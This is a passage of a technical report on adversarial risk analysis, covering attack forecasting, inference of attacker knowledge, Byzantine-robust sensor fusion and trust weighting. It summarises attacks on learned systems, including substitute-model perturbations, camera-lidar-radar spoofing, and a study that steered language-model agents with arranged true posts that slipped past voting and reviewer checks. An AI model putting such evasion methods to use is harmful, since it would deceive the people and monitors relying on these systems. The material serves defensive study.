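Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike valves, can read a risk assessment and act on it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He picks the third, so the ranking is wrong because he read it. Another attacker, unsure of his own chances, picks whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

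Both examples depend on the attacker seeing the forecast. In adversarial risk analysis, the attacker sees at most the defender's choice, and the forecast already accounts for the attacker's response to that choice. Keeping the forecast secret therefore resolves both cases. Brown and Cox seem to accept this, since they go on to discuss a problem that remains when the assessment is secret.

An attacker can strike port A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or port B, with a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. The attacker chooses B on these figures, so the defender should put everything into defending B. But the attacker may first research whether an attack would work. The table shows the attacker's choices and the expected deaths calculated from the paper's figures.

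| What he can find out in advance | P(attack A) | P(attack B) | Expected deaths, defend B only | Expected deaths, defend both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's experts may be perfectly calibrated and still recommend the wrong defence, because the attacker will act on information they lack. Brown and Cox advise the defender to treat all three rows as possible and minimise the worst expected loss, which means defending both ports. They call the rows an uncertainty set, but in this report's terms they are an ambiguity set.

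Their figures also don't support their claim that the defender's risk is lowest in the last row, which they explain by saying that an attacker who learns that neither attack would work doesn't attack. The probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but every attack he then makes succeeds. The probability of a successful attack therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.72, and expected deaths under the defender's best defence more than double.

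Another of their examples should worry anyone who estimates attack forecasts from logs. The figures are invented.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both kinds of attacker, and A looks more dangerous in the last row only because elite attackers have mostly been using it. A defender who sees only that row concludes that A is the greater weakness and hardens her system against it. If her new defence pushed everyone towards B and each group's success rate with B stayed the same, the overall share of successful attacks would rise from 29 to 49 percent. The logs of a fraud detector mix skilled and unskilled attackers in the same way.

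Ezell and Collins answered in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack.

That last step goes too far, because the defender can put a probability on what the attacker has learned without knowing what it is. If only the first two rows of the port table are possible, and r is her probability for the second, defending B alone is better as long as r is below 62.5 percent. Brown and Cox themselves say that decision trees or game trees can model the attacker's future information. They object that the official method skipped this modelling and took the final number from experts.

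Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared the methods on one problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They found that judging the probabilities of an attacker's decisions directly is complex, above all because the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and related methods break this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk changes when the defence changes. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, also argue for using adversarial risk analysis in counterterrorism. None of this shows that the smaller judgements are accurate.

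Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) for the claim that experts predict the acts of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell pointed to a crisis-warning system funded by the US military, whose standards were 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. In reply, Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system, which found that simple models that mostly predicted more of the same came close to those standards but, by construction, missed every conflict that started or stopped. A fraud team that forecasts "same as last month" can likewise score well while missing every change in what attackers do.

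### People in the attacker's role

Adversarial risk analysis usually assumes that the attacker finds his best option, and people often don't. Quantal response is the standard way to model their mistakes. The probability that the attacker chooses attack a is

exp(λ · gain from a) / (sum of the same quantity over all his options),

so better attacks are more likely but never certain. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect play.

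In the small example with fusion, the attacker's payoff is −1 for attacking the image and 14 minus the cost for attacking both channels. With λ = 1 and a cost of 15, he attacks both channels 21 percent of the time and the defender's expected loss is 7.4. With a cost of 13, he attacks both 67 percent of the time and her expected loss is 13.5. If he always chose his best option, the same drop in cost would raise her loss from 4 to 18. Allowing for his mistakes therefore makes her expected loss less sensitive to the exact cost, though she also has to estimate λ.

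Experimenters have measured such behaviour by paying people to attack simulated targets after seeing how heavily each is guarded. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) ran 11,102 games with 547 people. They replaced the gain in the formula with a weighted sum of the chance of being caught, the reward and the penalty, and fitted the weights to data. A defender who planned against this model did significantly better than one who used a leading robust method, which limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without predicting them. Security intelligence experts played more rationally than the online workers. A defender using the fitted model against these experts still did better than one who assumed perfect rationality, but had a smaller lead over one who used the robust method.

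The experimenters showed these players the rewards, the penalties and the level of guarding. The model has done less well outside the laboratory. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on poaching records from a national park in Uganda. An ensemble of decision trees, which uses patterns in past attacks without modelling the poacher's reasoning, predicted attacks better than quantal-response models. This result supports forecasting from data where data are plentiful, but it is weaker evidence of how poachers would react to a pattern of patrols that nobody has tried.

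### What attackers of deployed models do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) use industry case studies in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* to argue that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics instead of calculating the most damaging change to an input. For example, phishing pages evaded an image-based detector with tricks such as blurred or cropped company logos.

ATLAS, the US research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks, includes a larger case. Two people in China passed a local tax system's face check by hijacking the camera feed and substituting animated photographs, and fraudulently collected about $77 million. The masks and deepfakes in the ID.me figures from the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues are the same kind of attack.

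If attackers generally pick the easiest attack that works, a forecast should start with the effort and money each attack requires, and a minimax defence against computed perturbations prepares for a rare kind of attacker. But this evidence is more useful for predicting the style of an attack than the particular attack. The defender still has to work out which easy attack to expect, and the camera hijack lay outside any set of small changes to pixels.

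The records can't supply rates either. ATLAS mixes criminal incidents with exercises by security researchers, and any such catalogue leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. The victim of a successful computed perturbation would see only an unexplained error and wouldn't know to report an attack, so crude attacks may be over-represented. Attackers may also use crude methods only because they still work, and a defender who blocked those methods would change the attackers' incentives.

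In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Department of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues reached a similar view of military systems. They imagined an attacker trying to hide a valuable object from a defender who searches with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Learned models process all three, and people check the detections. The researchers concluded that adversarial attacks on these models pose less risk than academic work implies, because the attacks require a lot of knowledge, many of the published methods are infeasible, and the attacker often has a cheaper and more effective option.

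An attacker could break into the defender's network and alter the images before they reach the model. Anyone with that access could do worse damage in other ways, so the study assumes that the attacker must physically change the object, for example with paint or stickers. A forecaster who lists only attacks on the learned component would miss this reasoning, because the list would leave out the attacker's best alternative.

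To measure how much an attacker's knowledge helps, Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier that was 73 percent accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacker who did not have the model built a substitute and attacked that instead.

| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
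| Architecture only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

When the attacker with neither also had to train his substitute on blurrier pictures, accuracy was 20 percent. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10 percent, so all these attacks succeeded. This casts doubt on the claim that such attacks require a lot of knowledge. In this test, lacking knowledge made the attack only ten percentage points less effective, though the attacker had to collect and label his own pictures. An attacker's knowledge therefore matters to a forecast mainly because it affects how much work the attack takes.

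Zhang and colleagues warn that the rates apply to one simple model and one attack technique. They delivered the attacks digitally, which avoids the difficulty of making a painted pattern work from the air. The study also covers only hiding. The researchers left for later work the possibility that the same attacker might instead scatter decoys until the human checkers could not keep up.

### Working back from attacks to the attacker

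A defender who has recorded some attacks could try to infer the attacker from them. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, describe him by his knowledge K (what he believes the defender's model to be), his capability C and his objective O (how much he values moving each of the model's outputs). Together these three components determine his best attack on an input x, written α(x; K, C, O). Given k observed attacks αᵢ on inputs xᵢ, the method searches for the K, C and O that minimise

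Σ ‖ αᵢ − α(xᵢ; K, C, O) ‖,

the total distance between the attacks he made and the attacks that such an attacker would have made.

The search usually has many answers. Choi and colleagues prove that for a linear model and any observed attack, one can fix any two of the three components and find a value of the third that makes the attack optimal.

Attackers with different beliefs and abilities can make the same attack, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose an attacker believes a linear model's weights are w₁ and w₂, and changing input i by δᵢ takes him kᵢδᵢ² units of effort. For any given total effort, his best attack changes the inputs in the ratio w₁/k₁ to w₂/k₂. Suppose the defender sees changes in the ratio 2 to −1. The attacker could know the true weights, 2 and −1, and find both inputs equally easy to change (k₁ = k₂ = 1). Or he could wrongly believe the weights are 1 and −1,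 but need half as much effort to change the first input (k₁ = 0.5, k₂ = 1). Seeing more attacks on the same model would not help the defender tell these two attackers apart, since both would change the inputs in the same ratio every time.

The two attackers would behave differently if the defender changed the model. If she moved to weights of 1 and 3 and both attackers found out, the first would change the inputs in the ratio 1 to 3 and the second in the ratio 2 to 3. An attack forecast π(a | d) has to cover defences she hasn't tried, and two explanations of the same past behaviour can disagree about those defences. The same problem arises in a different form with Brown and Cox's elite and ordinary attackers.

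The simulations are consistent with the proof. Choi and colleagues score recovery so that 1 means finding the true component and 0 means doing no better than the initial guess. Against linear models, the inferred attacker reproduced the observed attacks almost perfectly. But the recovery score for the attacker's capability fell from 1.00 with two inputs to 0.17 with eight and 0.07 with sixteen, even with some extra information about its form. On real datasets, some estimates of the components were much worse than the initial guess.

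With a slightly more complex model, a polynomial of degree two, the best attack differs from input to input, so each observation adds information. The attacker's capability and objective could then be recovered almost fully on artificial data, but its knowledge could not. With twelve inputs, the score for knowledge was just under 0.5 after 100 attacks and barely higher after 5,000.

A defender may not need to identify the attacker accurately. Choi and colleagues trained defences against an inferred attacker and measured the benefit as a share of what they would have gained by knowing the true one. The share was 89 to 100 percent when they inferred the attacker's knowledge. When they inferred the attacker's objectives, it was 72 to 105 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for a control that had the same background information but no observed attacks. On one set of handwritten digits, the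 method recovered almost nothing about the attacker's knowledge but still obtained 95 to 97 percent of the benefit.

These are shares of small benefits. On those digits, knowing the attacker exactly raised the average probability of the right class by only 0.065, and in most of the other settings by 0.02 to 0.04. The paper reports only settings where the benefit was large enough to measure, so it leaves out the tests of capability. The defender also has a good deal of help. The attackers are simulated, she knows the mathematical form of their decision problem, and she can compare the original inputs with the altered ones, whereas a spam filter receives only the altered message.

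### What an accurate model of the opponent is worth

Even a good forecast may not improve the decision much. In *Adversarial Graph Traversal*, Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit by simulating a convoy crossing a city during an insurgency, with the city represented as a grid of 36 junctions. The commander incurs a penalty for each road she takes and collects a payoff the first time she reaches each junction, but she knows neither amount in advance. Before each move, the insurgent leader can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction by 30 percent.

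She considers two types of opponent, which correspond to low levels of level-k reasoning. Type 0 cuts the best neighbouring junction. Type 1 expects her to avoid that one and usually cuts the second best. She starts by thinking the two types equally likely and learns from what she finds. Suppose she moves to a junction that she thought 80 percent likely to be the best and 15 percent likely to be the second best, and receives a payoff that is ten times as probable if the junction has been cut as if it hasn't. The relative likelihood of that payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 = 8.2 for type 0 and 0.15 × 10 + 0.85 = 2.35 for type 1, so the probability that this cut came from a type 0 opponent is 78 percent. The method counts each junction as a fraction of one observation, so her overall estimate for type 0 rises only from 50 to 59 percent.

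The experiment crossed four factors:

- how she searches for a route (one step ahead, three steps ahead, or a distance that depends on how much her beliefs have just changed);
- the opponent (none, type 0 or type 1);
- her beliefs about payoffs (accurate, 10 percent too low or 10 percent too high);
- whether she plans for an opponent or ignores the possibility.

The researchers ran each of the 54 combinations on the same 100 simulated networks. The average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. According to the paper, planning for an opponent raised the reward by about 5 points when there was one and lowered it by nearly 5 when there wasn't.

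If the gain from planning for an opponent who is present equals the loss from planning for one who is absent, she should plan for an opponent when she thinks the probability that he is present is above 50 percent. The paper's analysis of variance suggests an average gain of at most about 3.4 points. With a loss of about 4.5 points, the threshold would be nearer 57 percent. In the same analysis, the opponent's presence accounts for about 66 percent of the variation in rewards, and the interaction between his presence and her planning for him accounts for less than 1 percent. She therefore loses most of what he takes from her whether or not she plans for him.

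The test also favours modelling, because the real opponent was always one of the two types she considered and she knew the size of the cut. Errors of 10 percent in her beliefs about payoffs made almost no difference when an opponent was present. Adding a third type, "no opponent", would let her learn that she was alone and recover some of the loss.

### How quickly forecasts age

A forecast based on attackers' costs goes out of date when those costs fall, and AI can lower them by doing work that used to need a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of task leading models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. That figure comes from a general suite of tasks, but recent models also exceeded the earlier trend on the Institute's own cyber tasks.

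Nobody has shown that the cost of an attack halves each time this length doubles, but if it did, the cost of attacking both channels in the small example would fall from 30 to below the threshold of 14 in under five months. The defender who thought the cost lay between 12 and 18 chose fusion by so narrow a margin that a fall of about 1 percent, which would take less than two days, would reverse her choice. Some costs would fall much more slowly, because although software can write a phishing page or train a substitute model, deceiving a radar takes a transmitter in the right place.

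How much this matters depends on how fast the defender can respond. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's radio and radar devices and the advantage went to whoever noticed and replaced a beaten device sooner. They estimate that developing a countermeasure for a learned system takes days to weeks, sending out a software update takes hours, and retraining staff takes weeks. They give no estimate for the time needed to notice an attack, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alarms. A forecast that is good for a month is enough for a defender who notices attacks quickly, but not for one choosing radar hardware for the next ten years, who has more reason to use wide ranges or a worst case.

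### Scoring forecasts made in advance

Experiments could settle much of this dispute. Defenders would write down attack forecasts before the event, keep them from the attackers, and score them afterwards. The Brier score, a common choice, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an attack and 0 for none. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.36 if the attack comes and 0.16 if it doesn't. Stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score.

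Forecasters have already made predictions about world politics on a large scale. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that training people in probability, putting them in teams and grouping the best performers together all improved their scores. This weakens the pessimistic reading of earlier results by Tetlock, who was also one of the researchers on the 2014 study. However, the questions concerned public events, and few of the people involved were trying to mislead the forecasters.

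Poachers are a closer comparison to attackers of learned systems. Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017), in *Taking It for a Test Drive*, predicted where poachers would set snares in a Ugandan conservation area and sent rangers to search for five months. The rangers found more snares where the model had predicted more.

In a comparable test for a learned system, analysts should also compare the forecasts with a baseline of "same as last month" and separately score the periods when attackers changed tactics, since the crisis-warning models failed during periods of change. The defender should vary her defence at random where the stakes are low, because otherwise she only sees how attackers respond to her current defence. She also needs a way to find attacks that succeeded unnoticed, such as careful manual checks on a random sample of cases.

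Whether such a test is possible depends on the number of encounters. In the small example, the choice between fusion and waiting depended on whether the attack probability was 0.4 or below 0.357. Telling those two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 520 encounters with the same kind of attacker. A large mail provider meets that many spammers in minutes and can test its forecasts before they go out of date. A military commander may never meet the same opponent 520 times, so she will have to base her forecasts on what she can learn about his equipment, costs and alternatives.

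## Decisions that rest on several sensors

A defender who cannot forecast the attacker well may add sensors to rely less on the forecast, so that if he deceives one sensor, she still has reports from the others. In the small example, fusing the image and radar reports cuts her loss from 20 to 6 when he attacks only the image, but she still loses 18 if he tampers with both. Extra sensors therefore protect her only to the extent that he is unlikely to tamper with all of them together.

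### Combining honest reports

Fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate or decision. Suppose each sensor reports either "target" or "no target". By Bayes' rule, the odds of a target after reports r₁, r₂ and so on are

odds before the reports × p(r₁ | target)/p(r₁ | no target) × p(r₂ | target)/p(r₂ | no target) × …

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the sensors err independently, meaning that, for a given true state, a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.

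If three sensors are each right 90 percent of the time, the prior odds of a target are even, and all three report a target, then each report multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The final odds are 729 to 1, so the probability of a target is 0.9986.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each report counts for or against a target with the weight

ln( accuracy / (1 − accuracy) ).

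A sensor that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one that is right half the time has a weight of zero. A sensor that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the defender treats its reports as evidence for the opposite. Engineers call this weighting the Chair-Varshney rule, after the two researchers who published it in 1986. With even prior odds and equally accurate sensors, it amounts to a majority vote.

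### Independent and shared compromise

Now suppose an attacker compromises each sensor independently with probability 0.2, and a compromised sensor reverses its report. A report is then correct with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so each report of a target multiplies the odds by 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. Three such reports give odds of about 23 to 1, or a 0.96 probability of a target.

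A shared compromise is a single attack that corrupts several sources at once. If one attack reverses all three reports with probability 0.2, the reports are no longer independent. The defender has to average over whether the attack happened before she compares the two states:

- p(all three report a target | target) = 0.8 × 0.9³ + 0.2 × 0.1³ = 0.5834
- p(all three report a target | no target) = 0.8 × 0.1³ + 0.2 × 0.9³ = 0.1466

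The probability of a target is now 0.5834/(0.5834 + 0.1466), or 0.80. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of sensors.

| Sensors, all reporting a target | No attacker | Independent compromise | Shared compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.96 | 0.799 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | 0.800 |

Under shared compromise, the probability can never exceed 1 minus the probability of the attack, however many sensors agree. Testing the sensors one at a time would not distinguish shared from independent compromise, because each sensor is right 74 percent of the time under both. Tracking how often the sensors agree would not reveal a shared attack either. All three agree in 73 percent of cases with or without one, whereas independent compromise lowers that to 42 percent. Whoever acts on the fused estimate needs to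 know which kind of compromise it allows for.

Adding a sensor that the attacker cannot reach helps far more than adding another exposed one. If a fourth, equally accurate sensor is out of the attacker's reach and also reports a target, the odds rise ninefold and the probability goes from 0.80 to 0.97. Even one exposed sensor and one protected sensor give a probability of 0.96 when both report a target, which no number of exposed sensors could match. Using several learned models on the same camera doesn't provide this protection. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack built on a substitute model can also deceive the real one, so a second classifier may well fail along with the first.

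A target can become less probable as more sensors agree that there is one. Suppose the shared attack makes every sensor report a target whether or not there is one. When all sensors report a target, the probability that it is real peaks at 0.80 with two sensors and falls to 0.71 with ten, because ten unattacked sensors would all report a real target only 35 percent of the time. If the attacker fakes reports only when there is no target, the probability after 30 unanimous reports would be only 0.17.

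*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect for witnesses at an identity parade. Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They also assume that in 1 percent of parades a hidden flaw leads each witness to pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt then stays below 95 percent however many witnesses unanimously pick the suspect. They find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges condemned him to death.

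### Dishonest nodes as a game

These calculations take the attacker's behaviour as fixed. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) models an attacker who adapts. Engineers call a dishonest node in a network a "Byzantine". In the paper's model, each of 20 nodes sends a fusion centre yes-or-no reports on m separate states, such as whether each of several radio channels is busy. Each node's observations are wrong 10 percent of the time, and a dishonest node also flips each report with probability P before sending it.

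The centre decides all m states together, because a node's reports on several states help to reveal whether it is honest. If each node is dishonest with probability α, the centre picks the sequence of states that maximises the product, over all nodes, of

(1 − α) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1ᵐ⁻ᵏ + α · (1 − δ)ᵏ · δᵐ⁻ᵏ,

where k is how many of the node's reports match that sequence and δ = 0.1(1 − P) + 0.9P is the chance that a dishonest node's report is wrong. Suppose α is 0.3 and dishonest nodes always flip. A node whose four reports all contradict the true states is then dishonest with probability 0.9996, and the centre in effect reverses its reports and uses them.

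An attacker who always flips therefore gives information away if the centre can identify his nodes. If he flips half the time, δ is 0.5 and his nodes send pure noise, which neither misleads nor helps the centre. The attacker chooses P and the centre assumes a value for it, each without knowing the other's choice. Abrardo and colleagues modelled this as a zero-sum game over the error rate. They let each side choose among six values from 0.5 to 1 and estimated the error rate for each pair from 50,000 simulated trials.

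| Dishonest nodes among 20 | Attacker's choice, 4 states | Majority vote, error | Game-based rule, 4 states | Game-based rule, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each with probability 0.3 | Always flip | 7.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Each with probability 0.4 | Always flip | 23.9% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| Each with probability 0.45 | Always flip | 36.2% | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Exactly 6 | Flip half the time | 1.7% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
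| Exactly 8 | Randomise between the two | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Exactly 9 | Always flip | 27.9% | 5.5% | 0.16% |

The average number of dishonest nodes is nine in both the third row and the last, but with ten states the error is 33.1 percent in one and 0.16 percent in the other. The errors differ because the chance of a dishonest majority differs. If dishonest nodes always flip, 11 dishonest and 9 honest nodes produce reports that look exactly like those of 9 dishonest and 11 honest nodes observing the opposite states. The centre can sort the nodes into two groups, but it has only their sizes to judge by when deciding which group is honest.

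This sets a lower bound on the error of any fusion rule. When α is below one half, the centre does best by trusting the larger group. It is then wrong whenever more than ten nodes are dishonest, and half the time when exactly ten are. The minimum error is therefore about 3, 19 and 33 percent for α of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45, so with ten states the game-based rule already does almost as well as any rule could.

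The game covers only part of the problem of shared compromise. One attacker controls all the dishonest nodes, but each node flips its reports independently of the others. The centre isn't told which nodes are dishonest, but it needs some information about how many there are. In one version of the game it is told only that they are a minority, and its error is 2.1 percent with four states and 0.07 percent with ten.

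### A neural network as the fusion rule

*Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks* (Kallas, 2024) replaces the formula with a neural network that estimates the states from the whole table of reports. Kallas trained it on simulated attacks in which 0 to 100 percent of the nodes were dishonest and the flipping probability ranged from 0.1 to 1. In some simulations, the dishonest nodes synchronised their attacks by agreeing on a false sequence of states and reporting on that instead of the true one. The trained network takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per decision.

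Kallas compared the network with the rules in the table above, again with 20 nodes, 10 percent honest error and dishonest nodes that always flip. He reports no errors for α of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45. Those results lie below the floor, so they can't be right for the model he describes. The network may have learned some regularity in the simulated data that a real attacker need not repeat, such as the same nodes being dishonest in training and testing.

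Kallas also reports 99.97 percent accuracy for a single network trained on all the scenarios together, including those in which every node is dishonest. This result is doubtful too, because 20 nodes that always flip their reports look just like 20 honest nodes observing the opposite states. When fewer than a third of the nodes were dishonest, the network did worse than the game-based rule, with an error of 0.15 percent per state compared with 0.005 percent for ten states. Accuracy is therefore not a good reason to prefer the network, though its speed could matter in large systems, where the exact rule takes too long to compute.

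Later work has mostly kept the probability formula. *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* (2025) derives a fusion rule for radios that jointly check whether a channel is in use. It assumes that the share of dishonest nodes and how often they flip their reports are known at the centre, and that those nodes do not adapt to the centre. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) presents the fusion game alongside a scheme that gives each node a graded reputation instead of accepting or excluding it.

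*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) adds the option of declining to decide, much like waiting for a human in the small example. The adversary can replace a fraction ε of the samples. If he draws the replacements from a distribution u of his choosing, samples that should follow P₀ instead follow

(1 − ε) · P₀ + ε · u.

The adversary can use u to make this mixture resemble the alternative the tester is trying to rule out. The tester can then do no better than she could at telling that mixture from the alternative with no adversary present.

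### Cameras, lidar and radar

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance using laser pulses. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) points out that this design is safer only if an attacker cannot deceive all the sensors at once. The researchers computed the shape of an object that neither sensor's system would detect, 3D-printed it, and confirmed the effect with real devices. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later study in which a single object attacked camera, lidar and radar together. The sensors work on different physical principles but observe the same object, so an attacker can deceive them all by changing it.

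An attacker can sometimes compromise a system that combines several sensors by attacking only one of them. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a few dozen false lidar points compromised every type of camera-lidar fusion it tested. The tests covered five models that merged the two channels at different stages, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the software. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacks fusion models through the camera alone, even though lidar supplies most of their depth information. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found fusion very sensitive to camera attacks. Radar attacks had much less effect, which the paper attributes to filtering and the selective use of radar measurements.

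The Chair-Varshney rule limits how much one false report can change the odds, which in the three-sensor example is a factor of nine at most. A learned fusion model mixes the channels' internal features and has no built-in limit, so one corrupted channel can outweigh an intact one.

Learned fusion can also break down without an attacker. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tested detectors that had lost their lidar completely. Although the cameras still worked, the detectors' score fell to 0.0 on a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. Adding a camera-only path and a learned component that sets how much the system relies on each path raised the score to as much as 34.7. An attacker is harder to handle than a dead sensor, because he can make falsified sensor data look normal.

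### Weighting sources by trust

A defender can also estimate how far to trust each source while the system is running. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, do this for road junctions where vehicles and fixed sensors, which they call agents, send lists of the objects they see to a central computer. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Predict which objects each agent should be able to see, allowing for anything that blocks its view.
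2. Compare each agent's list with the combined picture. Matches count in the agent's favour, and mismatches count against it. Evidence from trusted agents and about trusted objects carries more weight.
3. Update the agent's trust, which is a/(a + b), where a is the weighted evidence in its favour and b is the weighted evidence against it.
4. Use that trust to scale the agent's influence on the estimated position of each object, and flag objects with low trust for closer examination.

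The defender can make trust easier to lose than to gain by giving negative evidence extra weight. Suppose an agent has a = 8 and b = 2, so its trust is 8/10, or 0.8, and it then contradicts the combined picture three times. Its trust falls to 8/13, or 0.62, if each contradiction counts once, and to 8/19, or 0.42, if each counts three times. One version of the method lets an agent recover by moving its trust gradually back towards the starting value when there is no new evidence. The surveillance planner of Choi and Li, by contrast, never restores a threat model it has discarded.

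Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in a simulator with four agents. When one agent reported false objects at fixed positions, trust weighting removed 94 percent of the error that the attack had added. When two of the four reported false moving objects, it removed 76 percent on average. In a third test, one agent failed to report two real objects. Other agents could see those objects, so the combined picture stayed accurate even without trust weighting, but the method still identified the faulty agent. Each figure comes from a single simulated scene.

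The method can withstand attacks that compromise half the agents if their false objects don't match. But trust estimation relies on disagreement between agents, which a coordinated attack may not cause. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers could report the same false object, making it harder to identify unless the agents that contradict it are already highly trusted.

The same problem arises when the sources are language models. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, filled social media feeds with true posts arranged to suggest a rumour that no single post established. For each of 1,090 rumours, five runs of a model read the same feed and judged whether it supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumour in more than 65 percent of runs. Acceptance stayed above 50 percent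 after a majority vote, or after another model had reviewed the five reports and the feed. Because the five runs shared a model and a feed, their agreement added little evidence. A monitor that checked whether any single post directly supported the rumour improved the accuracy of decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

### What each approach recommends

In this version of the three-sensor example, the defender considers acting only when all three sensors report a target. Her loss is 0 if she acts on a real target, 30 if she acts on a false one, and 4 if she waits for confirmation, whether or not the target is real. She should act if the probability that there is no target is below 4/30, or about 13 percent. That probability is 0.14 percent with no attacker, 4 percent with independent compromise and 20 percent with shared compromise, so she acts in the first two cases and waits in the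 third.

The 20 percent figure assumes a fixed chance of attack, but a real attacker responds to her rule. Suppose he sees the rule, can only reverse all three sensors together, and gains 30 from each false action. All three report a target in 36.5 percent of encounters whether or not he reverses them. If she acts whenever all three report a target, an attack is therefore worth about 10.9 to him, and he attacks if it costs him less than that.

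*Adversarial machine learning and adversarial risk analysis in multi-source command and control* (Caballero, Friend and Blasch, 2021) applies adversarial risk analysis to decisions that draw on several sources. In the table, a defender using this method knows only a range for the attack's cost and treats every value in it as equally likely.

| Approach and assumption | Probability of a shared attack if she acts | Expected loss from acting | Recommendation |
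|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, he can reverse one sensor at most | 0 | 3 | Act |
| Worst case, he can reverse all three | 1 | 30 | Wait |
| Equilibrium, the attack costs 15 | 0 | 0.04 | Act |
| Equilibrium, the attack costs 8 | 1 | 30 | Wait |
| Adversarial risk analysis, cost 10 to 20 | 0.09 | 2.8 | Act |
| Adversarial risk analysis, cost 9.5 to 19.5 | 0.14 | 4.3 | Wait |

Each approach can recommend either action, depending on how it treats a shared attack. A worst-case defender must decide whether such an attack is possible, and an equilibrium defender must decide whether the attacker would gain from it. With adversarial risk analysis, the defender acts if she puts the probability of a shared attack below 13 percent, and lowering both ends of the cost range by half a unit changes her decision. If she knows only that the probability is between 5 and 20 percent, the worst expected loss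 is 6 if she acts and lower if she waits, so under the worst-case rule she waits. Under the minimum-regret rule she acts, because the maximum regret is 2.0 from acting and 2.5 from waiting.

She may gain more by changing the sensors than by refining the estimate. Suppose she moves one of them to a separate network, so that the attack reverses only the other two. The attacker can then provoke a false action only if the protected sensor also makes a mistake, which it does one time in ten. This lowers the value of the attack to him from 10.9 to about 1.2, which is less than any of the costs in the table. The equilibrium and adversarial risk analysis defenders would both act at all of those costs. A worst-case defender would still wait, because the protected sensor could make a mistake while the other two are reversed. The attacker could also still break the sensors' agreement when there is a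 real target, which would make the defender wait and cost her 4.

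## Command structures with learned components

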